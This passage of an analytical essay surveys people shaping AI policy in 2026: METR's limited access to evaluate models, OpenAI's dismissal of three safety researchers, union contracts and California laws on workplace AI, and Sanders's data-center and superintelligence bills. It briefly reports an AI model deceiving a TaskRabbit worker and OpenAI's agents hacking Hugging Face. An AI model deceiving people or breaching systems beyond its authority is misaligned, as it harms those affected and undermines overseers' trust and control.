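As a result, outsiders can't check some of the most important claims or judge whether the hidden evidence is as strong as METR believes. The missing material includes METR's reasons for thinking that AI causes most of the acceleration, and its analysis of bottlenecks, such as a shortage of compute for experiments, which would help show whether the acceleration will continue. The remaining evidence is an index whose speed-up varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method.

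Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation, but wants Congress to subpoena the full version. That would be sensible, because officials could read the evidence without publishing it, and Anthropic could not choose which parts they saw.

METR's independence has held up fairly well so far. It criticized Anthropic in May and got deeper access in August, so Anthropic evidently did not punish it. But Anthropic is only one company, and it advertises its concern for safety.

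On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI says an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

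The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak says that talking to METR was his job and that he heard the problem was how he communicated with it. In a letter, the researchers wrote that they feared the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. Employees can break a rule on confidential information while trying to help an outside evaluator, and a company with valuable secrets needs such rules. The dismissals may still harm evaluators' work, even if OpenAI is right about every fact. METR depends on employees to explain what the data mean and to mention things it hasn't thought to ask about. People who have just seen three colleagues lose their jobs will probably check with a lawyer before talking to an evaluator, or say less. Clear written rules on what staff may tell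 an evaluator would protect both the company and the staff.

### Arvind Raman and Zhou Bowen

Two other honorees test AI models with a government behind them. Neither has much more power than Barnes to make a developer cooperate.

| Honoree | Access to unreleased models | Power to change or stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| Beth Barnes, METR | By agreement with the developer | None |
| Arvind Raman, CAISI | By agreement with the developer | None directly, but he can warn other parts of the government |
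| Zhou Bowen, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Full access to his laboratory's own; others by agreement | Only over his laboratory's own models |

Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, heads NIST, which writes technical standards and does not regulate companies. CAISI, its AI center, tests unreleased models only because three developers agreed to it in May. Raman can ask other developers to agree, but he cannot order them to hand over a model or delay the release of one that does badly in testing. Congress has not yet passed any of the bills that would let the government block a dangerous model.

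He does have some advantages over Barnes. CAISI can work with security agencies that have information about weapons and cyberattacks that no nonprofit is allowed to see. Its opinion also carries weight with other federal departments, which buy a lot of software. After Anthropic's experience with the Pentagon, an AI company would be unwise to assume that it can refuse a request from Washington without consequences.

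Evaluators depend much less on the developer's permission when a model is open-weight. They can study it for as long as they like, and the developer cannot redact the results, but their tests come too late to affect the release. In September 2025, CAISI reported that the models it had tested from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were weaker and less secure than leading American models.

Zhou directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute that builds and tests models. In 2025, the laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models. It sets "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning. Zhou can have his laboratory's models changed if they cross a line, which neither Barnes nor Raman can do for any model. But he has a reason to judge those models leniently, and other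 Chinese developers don't have to adopt the framework.

The Cyberspace Administration of China holds the power to impose requirements on Chinese developers. Companies that offer chatbots and similar services to the public in China must complete a security assessment and register with the regulator. Zhou's research may influence what officials ask for, and METR's may do the same in Europe, where METR gives technical help to the European Commission's AI Office. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to a general-purpose model on the EU market, restrict its sale and fine its developer.

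## Liz Shuler and bargaining over AI at work

Liz Shuler leads the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions. The law obliges an employer to negotiate with its workers' union, so unions are in a stronger position with employers that want to use AI than Beth Barnes is with AI developers, who can refuse to show her an unreleased model.

### What Shuler and the AFL-CIO can do

Shuler's parents both worked at Portland General Electric in Oregon, her father as a power lineman, according to her official AFL-CIO biography. In 1993 the local branch of the electrical workers' union, the IBEW, hired Shuler, and she helped the company's clerical staff organize. She later lobbied Congress for the IBEW and became the AFL-CIO's chief financial officer in 2009. She took over as president in August 2021, after Richard Trumka died, and is the first woman in the job. In June 2026 she won another five-year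 term.

The AFL-CIO's member unions, not the federation itself, sign contracts with employers and decide when to strike. The federation lobbies, campaigns in elections, trains union staff and tries to get unions with different interests to agree on a policy. Its state branches do much the same in state capitals. Shuler cannot make a member union follow the federation's policy, and a union that dislikes it enough can leave, as the Teamsters did in 2005.

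TIME's *Liz Shuler* (2026) is mostly about political pressure. In February, labor leaders warned California Governor Gavin Newsom that if he opposed AI regulation, he could lose their support for a possible 2028 presidential run. TIME calls this the opening move in Shuler's effort to make AI a central political issue.

The federation puts more weight on contracts. In its statement, which appears in The School Leader's *AFL-CIO President Liz Shuler Named to TIME’s Fourth Annual List* (2026), it credits her leadership with "key protections in union contracts" as well as progress on legislation. It also mentions the Technology Institute she founded in 2021 and a task force on state and local AI rules. Member unions negotiated those contracts, so Shuler deserves only part of the credit for them.

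### How a union gains a say over AI

Once most of the workers in a workplace have chosen a union, federal law requires the employer to bargain with it in good faith over pay, hours and working conditions. The employer generally can't change these during talks. The duty to bargain gives the union time and information, but if talks reach a genuine deadlock, the employer can impose its last offer, and the union's main remaining option is to strike.

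The duty to bargain also has gaps. In 1981 the Supreme Court held that an employer closing part of its business for economic reasons had to bargain over the effects on workers, but not over the decision itself. A company that shuts a call center and has software answer the phones could argue that it only has to discuss severance and transfers. Many contracts also contain a management-rights clause, which lets the employer choose its equipment. A union can avoid these arguments by negotiating specific contract terms on AI.

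The most basic term is advance notice. A union that hears about a new system months before it arrives can ask what the system does, what data it collects and whose work it will change. If the union hears only after the system arrives, the employer has already paid for it and has good reason to keep it.

Other terms limit what the employer may do with the system. The principles in the AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2025) call for workers to know what data employers collect about them and to consent to it. They also call for human review of automated decisions and a right to appeal those on scheduling, pay, discipline, hiring and firing. An appeal matters because software can count a worker's idle minutes without recording that a machine had broken down.

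Unions ask for retraining, severance pay or a transfer to other work when AI changes or eliminates jobs. Performers face another problem because a studio can make a digital replica, a computer-generated copy of a performer's voice or appearance, and keep using it after the performer has finished working. Their unions ask studios to get the performer's consent for each use and to pay for it.

### Three contracts

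Film and television writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. The Writers Guild of America then signed a contract that barred studios from treating AI output as a writer's work or as source material. This protected writers' pay and credit, because a studio could otherwise have generated a rough script and hired a writer at a lower rate to fix it. A studio could not require writers to use AI, and it had to tell them if any material it gave them came from AI. Writers could use AI themselves if the studio agreed.

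The contract, which ran until May 2026, left open whether AI developers could train on writers' scripts. The Guild reserved the right to object, but the contract was with the studios, and writers had no way to bargain with the developers. They usually can't sue either, because studios own the copyright in most scripts. In December 2024 the Guild's leaders urged the studios to take AI companies to court. Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025, but over pictures of their characters rather than scripts.

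The Culinary Union in Las Vegas negotiated five-year contracts in November 2023 for about 40,000 workers at MGM Resorts, Caesars and Wynn. The casinos must warn the union before they bring in technology that affects jobs, and must train workers to use it. Workers who lose their jobs to technology get $2,000 for each year of service.

Shuler has complained about AI programs that replace Las Vegas bartenders and cannot tell when a guest has drunk too much. Under the Culinary contracts, a casino that replaced a bartender with 15 years of service would owe that bartender $30,000. Most casinos would save more than that in a year on pay and benefits, so the payment probably wouldn't stop a casino whose machine worked well. Neither the union nor the casinos seem to publish how many workers have received the money.

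Video game performers got terms on digital replicas in July 2025, after a strike of nearly eleven months. A game company must get a performer's consent to use a digital replica, describe the intended use, and pay at least a minimum rate. Performers can also suspend their consent to new material during a strike. Otherwise, a company could keep producing new lines with strikers' replicas, which would make striking almost useless.

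A dispute over the game *Fortnite* during that strike shows why performers need a union as well as a right of consent. The game's maker used AI to give Darth Vader the voice of James Earl Jones. The late actor's family had given permission, but they could not consent for the living actors who might have imitated him. The performers' union, SAG-AFTRA, filed a charge with the federal labor board, arguing that the company had replaced work its members do without notice or bargaining.

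These are favorable cases because performers and writers can stop a production by walking out, and the Culinary Union represents much of the workforce on the Las Vegas Strip. A union with a few hundred members at a large insurer would have trouble getting similar terms.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, a November 2026 brief, also concludes that bargaining has already won limits on surveillance and protections against job loss. The brief is not an independent assessment, because Shuler chairs the institute's board and the institute wrote it with the AFL-CIO's Technology Institute. But employers did sign contracts containing these terms.

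### Bills in Congress

The AFL-CIO wants laws on AI, which can protect workers who have no union. In its October 2025 principles, the Workers First Initiative on AI, it asks lawmakers for stronger bargaining rights, limits on harmful uses of AI at work, copyright protection, better training, a role for workers in AI research, transparency, careful government purchasing and protection of civil rights.

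Little of this has become federal law. The federation's main request is the PRO Act, which would make it easier to form a union and raise penalties for employers who break labor law. Congress has considered versions of it since 2019. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, recommends passing it along with two bills from 2023, the Stop Spying Bosses Act and the No Robot Bosses Act, which would limit workplace surveillance and automated decisions.

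In November 2025, Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a bill that would have the Labor Department publish quarterly figures on layoffs, hiring and retraining tied to AI. In September 2026, Senator Mark Kelly proposed a bill that would tax large technology companies to pay for training and a stronger safety net. The presidents of the American Federation of Teachers and the Teamsters endorsed Kelly's bill, according to his office's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026).

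Unions have also had to defend state laws. In June 2026, two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also have required audits of the leading developers twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) lists labor unions among its critics. Congress has not passed the bill.

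### The California laws

The unions had their biggest success in California. In October 2025 Newsom vetoed the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have stopped employers from relying only on software to fire or discipline people. He shared the concerns of the bill's author but considered the rules too broad, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). The state branch of the AFL-CIO returned with a narrower bill, and on September 30, 2026 Newsom signed it along with three others on AI at work. The summaries below are based on Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

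| Law | What it does |
|---|---|
| SB 947 | Bars employers from firing or disciplining workers on the basis of software alone; if they rely mainly on software, a person must corroborate the decision with other information |
| SB 951 | Makes employers include information about AI in the advance notice of a mass layoff, relocation or closure, if AI wholly or substantially caused the job losses |
| AB 1883 | Restricts AI surveillance that infers workers' emotions or collects data from their nervous systems |
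| AB 1331 | Generally bans technological surveillance in workplace bathrooms |

SB 947 is better than a rule that only requires a human to sign off, because a busy manager could follow that rule by approving everything the software recommends. The law requires the manager to have some evidence besides the software's recommendation. California's labor commissioner and the courts will determine how much is enough.

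A larger gap in SB 951 is that it requires no notice when an employer cuts staff by not replacing people who leave, instead of through a mass layoff. The employer also has to judge whether AI was a substantial cause, and it may prefer to blame a weak market. The law does order a state study of AI's effect on hiring, which could reveal some of what the notices leave out.

TIME wrote in August that the federation's pressure on Newsom seemed to be working. It cited an executive order, signed less than four months after the February warning, that told state agencies to gather data, develop policies and look for early signs of disruption. But Chrissy Lynch, who leads the federation's Massachusetts branch, called the order "not helpful" and "just more research" in Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026).

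The September laws, which came after TIME published its list, are much better evidence of influence. Shuler said in a statement from the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) that they had passed despite "a massive corporate lobbying campaign". But the state branch and its president, Lorena Gonzalez, did most of the work, and the unions did not get everything they wanted. CalMatters' *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded* (2026) reports that Newsom initially passed over several bills, including two to protect health care workers.

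### Shuler's case

Shuler objects to employers bringing in AI without asking the people who will work with it, but says she is not against technology. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, she warned of a revolution if the people directing AI only wanted to replace workers and "put people out on the street with no path forward", according to Common Dreams (2026).

She made the case at more length at the National Press Club in Washington on April 28. National Press Club's *AFL-CIO's Shuler says AI will be labor's next big battleground* quotes her as calling unregulated AI "the single biggest threat to working people of our lifetime". She said an Amazon worker with back pain asked for different work, was refused because of an algorithm, and died on the job. Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026) describes what may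 be the same case differently, as a sick worker whom an AI system told to keep working or risk being fired. Neither report cites an investigation, so the story illustrates her worry but is weak evidence for it.

Her other evidence was a federation survey of more than 1,200 workers. About half said their employer already used AI, and 95% wanted a person to make decisions on hiring, firing and pay. Ninety-four percent wanted to know if AI was monitoring them, but only 7% said their employer had told them it was. Shuler calls this a ten-to-one gap. The survey shows how popular the rules would be, but it doesn't measure how many employers conceal AI monitoring, because some of the other 93% may work in places where no AI monitors anyone.

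Shuler also appeals to employers' interests. In *Can unions power the AI economy?* (Brady, 2026), she argues that the people who do the work know best how it gets done, so companies should involve them in developing new tools. Her example is a partnership that the AFL-CIO and Microsoft formed in December 2023. That month Microsoft's game company ZeniMax also agreed to tell its union when AI might affect members' work, and to bargain over the effects if asked.

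Shuler says no industrial transition has gone well. She cites the period after trade agreements moved factories abroad, when the government had no plan for the workers left behind. She thinks the country is about to repeat that mistake with AI.

### AI in the midterm elections

The plan for November's elections was to get 16 million union members to vote, 2 million more than in 2022, and to make a candidate's response to AI job losses a test for union support. TIME's figure of 16 million presumably included retirees or other people in union households, since the government counted only 14.7 million union members nationwide in 2025.

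The federation pressed both political parties. It invited no possible presidential candidates to its June convention in Minneapolis, but delegates passed a resolution telling politicians to choose between working people and technology companies' pursuit of profit. In October, *Trump och facket krockar om AI inför mellanårsvalet* (2026), an analysis in the Swedish working-life magazine Arbetsvärlden, described Shuler and President Trump as clashing over whether AI threatens jobs.

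Shuler's effect on the results is hard to identify because people vote for candidates for many reasons. The clearest votes on AI were local ones about data centers, and opponents won nearly all of them. Unions could hardly have organized popular resistance to the AI industry on that scale on their own, but the AFL-CIO's members disagree about data centers.

### How few workers have a union

In 1983, 20.1% of American wage and salary workers belonged to a union. By 2025 the rate was 10.0%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members — 2025* (2026). The bureau's *Union membership rate 10.0 percent in 2025* (2026) gives the rates for particular industries, and Bloomberg Law's *BLS Data Show Union Membership Stable Despite Challenges* (2026) gives those for the public and private sectors.

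| Workers | Union members in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Public sector | 32.9% |
| All wage and salary workers | 10.0% |
| Private sector | 5.9% |
| Professional and business services | 2.1% |
| Finance | 1.5% |

The Economic Policy Institute's *Union membership rose in 2025* puts the number of workers with a union contract at 16.5 million, or 11.2%, which is somewhat more than the number who belong to a union. But unions are weakest in much of the office work that language models do best, such as writing reports, analyzing accounts and programming.

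The Roosevelt Institute's *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance* answers that unions should organize in those same industries. The AFL-CIO aims to add at least 2 million members by 2032, according to North Shore AFL-CIO's *A Summary of Resolutions Passed at the 30th AFL-CIO Convention*. Even if all of them were new to unions and the workforce did not grow, the membership rate would reach only about 11.4%. In *Great union inflection point or dead cat bounce?* (2026), Capital Research Center, a group critical of unions, expects no union revival.

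Unions can help people who will never join one. SB 947 applies to California's non-union employers too, and it probably would not have passed without the unions' money and persistence. Shuler's lobbying therefore matters more to most office workers than any contract her members sign.

### Whether the rules slow useful AI

Industry groups said the 2025 version of the No Robo Bosses Act could cost employers more than $1 billion, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Governor Vetoes No Robo Bosses Act*. The California Chamber of Commerce also warned that it would discourage companies from adopting technology. California has around 18 million jobs, so $1 billion is about $55 per job. The bill that passed is narrower and should cost less, and most employers already involve a manager when they fire someone.

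The objection is stronger when a union blocks a technology outright. The East and Gulf coast dockworkers' contract, which runs until 2030, prohibits fully automated port terminals. The ban protects well-paid jobs, but if automated terminals would be cheaper, everyone who buys imported goods pays for it. AI could create the same tradeoff between jobs and prices in many more workplaces.

The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* argues that bargaining can improve how companies use technology. If an employer cannot simply use AI to cut wages or watch people more closely, it has more reason to train staff and give them tools that make them better at their jobs. The center's main example is Deutsche Telekom. The argument is plausible, but German law gives elected works councils a say over monitoring technology that American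 unions do not have, so the example may not apply well to the United States.

### The evidence on jobs

Shuler cites a March 2026 Goldman Sachs report that found AI could displace about 7% of American workers within ten years. That is more than 11 million people, or a little over a million a year. American employers already lay off or dismiss about 20 million people a year, so the economy could probably absorb an extra million a year if the losses were spread evenly. Absorbing them would be much harder if they hit a few occupations at once and the old jobs never came back.

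*Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that companies have already cited AI in tens of thousands of layoffs. But AI is a convenient explanation, since investors tend to prefer a company that is automating to one that is losing customers.

The best evidence of actual job losses concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford studied records from a large American payroll company. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen similarly. AI may not explain the whole decline, because interest rates rose in the same period and technology companies had overhired during the pandemic.

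Yale's Budget Lab looked at the whole economy in October 2025 and found no clear disruption since ChatGPT came out. The two findings are compatible, because companies can hire far fewer junior programmers without much change in national employment. In March 2026 Anthropic's economists also found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, but they saw signs of slower hiring of young ones. Anthropic has a stake in the subject, though its chief executive has predicted much larger job losses than its economists found.

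All three studies came out before the models of autumn 2026, which can finish some technical tasks that take a person a week. The studies are good evidence that AI had not caused mass unemployment by early 2026, but weak evidence about what will happen in 2027. The figures that Warner and Hawley want the government to collect would help, though employers would still have to report honestly why they cut jobs.

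The uncertainty weakens the case for expensive measures, such as paying employers to keep jobs that may not be in danger. It does little to weaken the case for notice, human review or limits on surveillance, because a worker wrongly fired by software is harmed even if total employment is rising.

### Construction unions and data centers

Data centers have divided the AFL-CIO because some members earn their living building them. Levy (2026) reports in *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers* that members of the electrical workers' Local 26, around Washington, D.C., do at least half of their work on data centers. A boilermakers' local in Pennsylvania that had taken on no apprentices for four years now has a class of more than 200. In March 2026 the federation's construction unions announced a training partnership with OpenAI.

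These unions have also lobbied for the industry, opposing a proposed halt to data center construction in Maine, which the governor vetoed, and an attempt to end a tax exemption in Virginia. The plumbers' president, Mark McManus, told Levy that the centers "would still be getting built" if his union opposed them. He has a point, since contractors could hire non-union workers, who do about two thirds of commercial construction. But unions would have little reason to lobby if they made no difference to what gets built. A Pennsylvania senator who wants stricter rules says the unions' opposition has made it hard to find support among her fellow Democrats.

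Other members see a threat to their own jobs. Tyler Turner, president of a union of office workers, argued in September that labor should unite against data centers because of the technology they make possible. AFSCME has different reasons. It represents public employees, who depend on tax revenue, and its resolution *Data Centers* (2026), adopted in August, says governments should not subsidize data centers. The resolution also tells local branches to consider supporting temporary bans while officials study the effects.

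The AFL-CIO handles the disagreement by attaching conditions to construction instead of opposing it. *Resolution 7* (2026), which delegates passed in June, calls for union labor in building and running data centers, and for their owners to pay a fair share of taxes, energy and water costs. It leaves decisions on tax breaks to each state. The part on data centers does not mention a ban. It appears under energy and electricity, several pages after the harsh words about "Big Tech billionaires" in the part on AI, so a reader could easily miss that both parts concern the same companies.

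This is a sensible compromise for a federation whose member unions can leave. It lets the electricians keep their work and gives AFSCME a starting point for its demands, which it has promised to pursue within the AFL-CIO. Shuler, who rose through the electrical workers' union, presumably understands better than most how much work its members would lose under a ban.

The compromise has drawbacks. About seven in ten Americans oppose an AI data center in their area, and Mills Rodrigo argues that the federation cannot make use of that opposition while its members are divided. The federation also gives up a source of power over AI developers that few others on TIME's list have. Developers need electricians and pipefitters as well as chips, and a threat to withhold that labor could get their attention faster than a bill in Congress, but the unions that could make the threat want the work.

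## Politicians, publishers, artists and celebrities on the list

Construction unions are unlikely to stop data center construction because they want the work. Congress could stop it by law, and Senator Bernie Sanders has been asking Congress to do so since March 2026. Sanders and several other honorees hold public office, own what they publish or have a large audience, but do not build, supply or test AI models. Most of them can change AI only if someone else acts, such as a majority in Congress or a judge.

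### Sanders's data center bill

Sanders's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), went to the commerce committee on March 25. It defines an AI data center as a site that trains or runs AI models at scale. A site also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and either delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or cools its hardware with liquid. This second test does not mention AI, so a large supercomputer for weather forecasting could fall under it. Twenty megawatts is small for the industry, since Anthropic's contract with AWS covers up to 250 times as much.

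All building and upgrading of such sites would stop, including work already under way, until Congress passed laws that met these conditions:

- The federal government approves AI products before their release.
- Workers share in the gains from AI, and policies prevent AI from displacing them.
- New data centers do not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies.
- New data centers create union jobs, and the communities they affect can reject them.

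One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly. The bill is therefore much stronger than the word "moratorium" suggests. The ban has no end date, and because most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, 41 senators could keep it in place by blocking the law that would lift it. Some of the conditions are also nearly impossible to meet in full, since almost any large building does some harm to the environment.

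To keep developers from building abroad instead, the bill would ban exports of AI chips and computers to any country without comparable laws. Probably no country has such laws today, so even Portugal, where Josh Payne's company Nscale has a site, would lose its supply from the United States. China would presumably suffer less than American allies, because it already cannot buy the best American chips and makes some of its own.

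Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June with nine cosponsors, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). In PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), the Associated Press had already judged the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber. Neither version has become law, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January.

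Local voters have done more than Sanders to stop data centers. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, reports that 46 of 47 measures restricting data centers passed in November. Sanders calls this "an unmistakable message" to Congress. He may have helped make opposition respectable, but people who worry about their electricity bills and water have their own reasons to oppose data centers.

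### The ban on superintelligence

In June Sanders proposed a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, to be paid into a public investment fund. By August he had written to Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, telling them to "stop building machines that humans cannot control", according to the Washington Examiner's *Sanders warns of AI disaster and calls for nationwide pause on development* (2026). He said that if they did not act, he and his colleagues would introduce a bill to pause AI development.

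In the letter, Senator Sanders's office argues for a compulsory policy by reminding the companies of their promises. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures, and Meta and OpenAI made similar statements in 2025. Anthropic's promise apparently comes from its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy that Beth Barnes helped develop.

TIME published its list on August 27. A week later, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill on advanced AI with Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who leads the House's progressives. They released the bill on September 23. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on other advanced AI until a new cabinet department has written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit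 their plans before building an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which presumably means that a court could dissolve them.

The bill's definition of superintelligence is its weakest part. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, includes any AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, any AI that someone could easily modify to do so, and any AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Superintelligence usually means AI far beyond human ability, so "match" sets a much lower bar.

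The bill's effect then depends heavily on which humans AI is compared with. The best models already match an average person at many kinds of writing, programming and mathematics, so a strict regulator could decide that products on sale today are illegal. The bill would have the new department supervise their destruction. A lenient regulator could wait to ban AI until it matched leading experts at nearly everything. Press reports describe the definition as covering AI that exceeds human ability, so the full text may be narrower than the summary.

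The bill would also ban what it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which raises a similar problem. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the capacity to deceive people, modify one's own functions and help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The weapons test is fairly clear, but the deception test could cover GPT-4, which nobody would call a superintelligence, because it deceived a TaskRabbit worker years ago.

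### The case for stopping

Sanders made his case at length on the Senate floor on December 1. He said he is not an expert but listens to people who are. He argued that a toy that killed or injured children would lead to an investigation, and that any state would shut down a restaurant that made its customers sick, yet Congress lets companies develop and release AI without even basic safeguards. He conceded that the fears may prove misplaced, but said he would "rather be safe than sorry".

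The comparison is a good argument for testing but a weaker one for a permanent ban, because a toy company can sell a toy again once it is safe. The data center bill cites a statement by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, among others, that calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Sanders's later bill includes no conditions for ending its ban. Congress could repeal the ban, but nobody would be allowed to build the systems that might show it was no longer necessary.

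A pause could also delay some of the medical breakthroughs that Casar himself expects from AI. The larger worry is that other countries would continue developing it. In the data center bill, Sanders quotes Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis as supporters of a slowdown, but both said they would support one if others slowed down too. Casar acknowledges that some people object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The superintelligence bill would direct the government to seek such agreements, but the pause would begin whether or not any had been reached.

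Some people in the industry accept that risk. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, names supporters of the bill who work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. One of them, the software engineer Swante Scholz, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the same dangers, praised Sanders and Casar but did not endorse the ban, and asked for "a more measured approach".

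### Other AI bills in Congress

Several members of Congress have proposed more measured bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), in the newsletter Transformer, compares three bills as they stood on December 4. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The table compares them with the Sanders bill.

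| Bill | Sponsors | Checks before release | Limits on the pace of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders, Casar | A new department must approve advanced systems | Permanent ban on superintelligence; pause on advanced AI until rules exist |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies test models | CAISI could limit how fast capabilities grow |
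| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | Independent organizations verify models; developers need approval | No direct limit |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan | Independent organizations verify models; no binding federal safety standards | No direct limit |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Sanders wants. CAISI can currently test unreleased models only if the developer agrees. The act would let it order companies to keep meaningful human oversight of their research, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The act would also make developers liable when their models cause unintended harm to outsiders, as OpenAI's agents did when they hacked Hugging Face.

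Most of the act would take 18 months to take effect, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. If the time horizons that METR measures kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow 32-fold in that time. Sanders's pause would start immediately, which is its main advantage over the other bills.

None of the four bills has passed. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bipartisan support has also been hard to keep. The FRONTIER Act began in July with three Republican sponsors (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*). Obernolte, who led the bill with Trahan, has not formally joined the revised version. Of the four, only the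 SAFE AI Act has Republican support, from Maloy.

### What Sanders could achieve in 2027

Democrats take control of Congress in January and plan many bills on AI and data centers, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). In *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, Gioino (2026) notes that only a president can formally declare a national emergency, but expects Sanders to try again with a Senate majority behind him.

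The Democratic majority may be too small to pass a bill that would make building superintelligence a crime. In a letter to two of his party's leaders, published by his office (2026), Senator John Hickenlooper writes that Democrats could hold as many as 56 seats, four short of the 60 votes they need for most bills. President Trump could also veto any bill that passed, and Congress would need two thirds of both chambers to override him. He is very unlikely to sign this one, since he told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

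Sanders may have more effect on what other politicians propose. Hickenlooper, a Democrat from Colorado, wants the Senate to create a select committee on AI and to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people in control. Both ideas are milder than Sanders's bill, and a senator who proposes them no longer looks extreme next to a colleague who wants to dissolve companies and send people to prison.

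This kind of influence is hard to show. The Hugging Face attack and Amodei's call for a slowdown also gave other senators reasons to act, and they might have proposed the same things if Sanders had stayed quiet. Transformer describes the other three as the serious frontier AI bills now on offer and doesn't mention his. But Sanders had already introduced two AI bills in the Senate when TIME chose him, which is more than most politicians who now talk about AI have done.

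An international ban would be even harder. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, another of TIME's Shapers, heads the UN's International Telecommunication Union. She can bring governments together, but an agreement on superintelligence would need the consent of the United States, where several leading developers are. Trump repeated his opposition to what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI in the same UN speech. As long as he holds that view, she has little chance of getting binding limits on the most capable models.

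### Publishers and artists

A.G. Sulzberger's company, The New York Times, is suing OpenAI, which requires neither Trump's consent nor 60 Senate votes. A court will have to decide the case unless the two sides settle. A newspaper company generally owns what its staff write, so unlike most screenwriters, it can go to court itself. If a publisher won such a case, developers that had not been sued would also have to take the ruling into account. A settlement would bind only the companies that signed it, and it might suit them better than it would suit other publishers.

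Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who co-founded the Creators Coalition on AI, has a weaker position. Studios are legally required to negotiate with the performers' union, but nobody has to negotiate with his coalition. He can embarrass those who refuse and try to persuade legislators to turn the coalition's demands into law. For this he needs access to powerful people, and TIME provides some. The State of AI reports that he and Bogdan-Martin were among the announced speakers at a TIME dinner in San Francisco on September 14, along with executives of the list's sponsors. Such a dinner is more useful to him, because he relies on persuasion, than to Larry Ellison, who can order a data center.

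TIME lists Gordon-Levitt as a Shaper but three other people from film and music as Innovators: Ben Affleck, the filmmaker Coerte Voorhees and Mikey Shulman, who runs the music company Suno. The editors seem to have separated artists who campaign about AI from those who work with it. The division is not very firm, since an artist can use AI and also object to how companies train or sell it. The State of AI mentions Affleck alongside Sanders and Sulzberger in a passage about the list's critics of AI.

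Artists who use AI have one advantage over those who campaign about it: they can show a studio a finished film instead of an argument. If the film is good and was cheap to make, other producers will probably copy the method, whatever the artist thinks of the consequences for actors and crews. The artist would then have influenced how people use AI, but only if others can get the technology at a similar price.

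### Paris Hilton and Liang Mong Song

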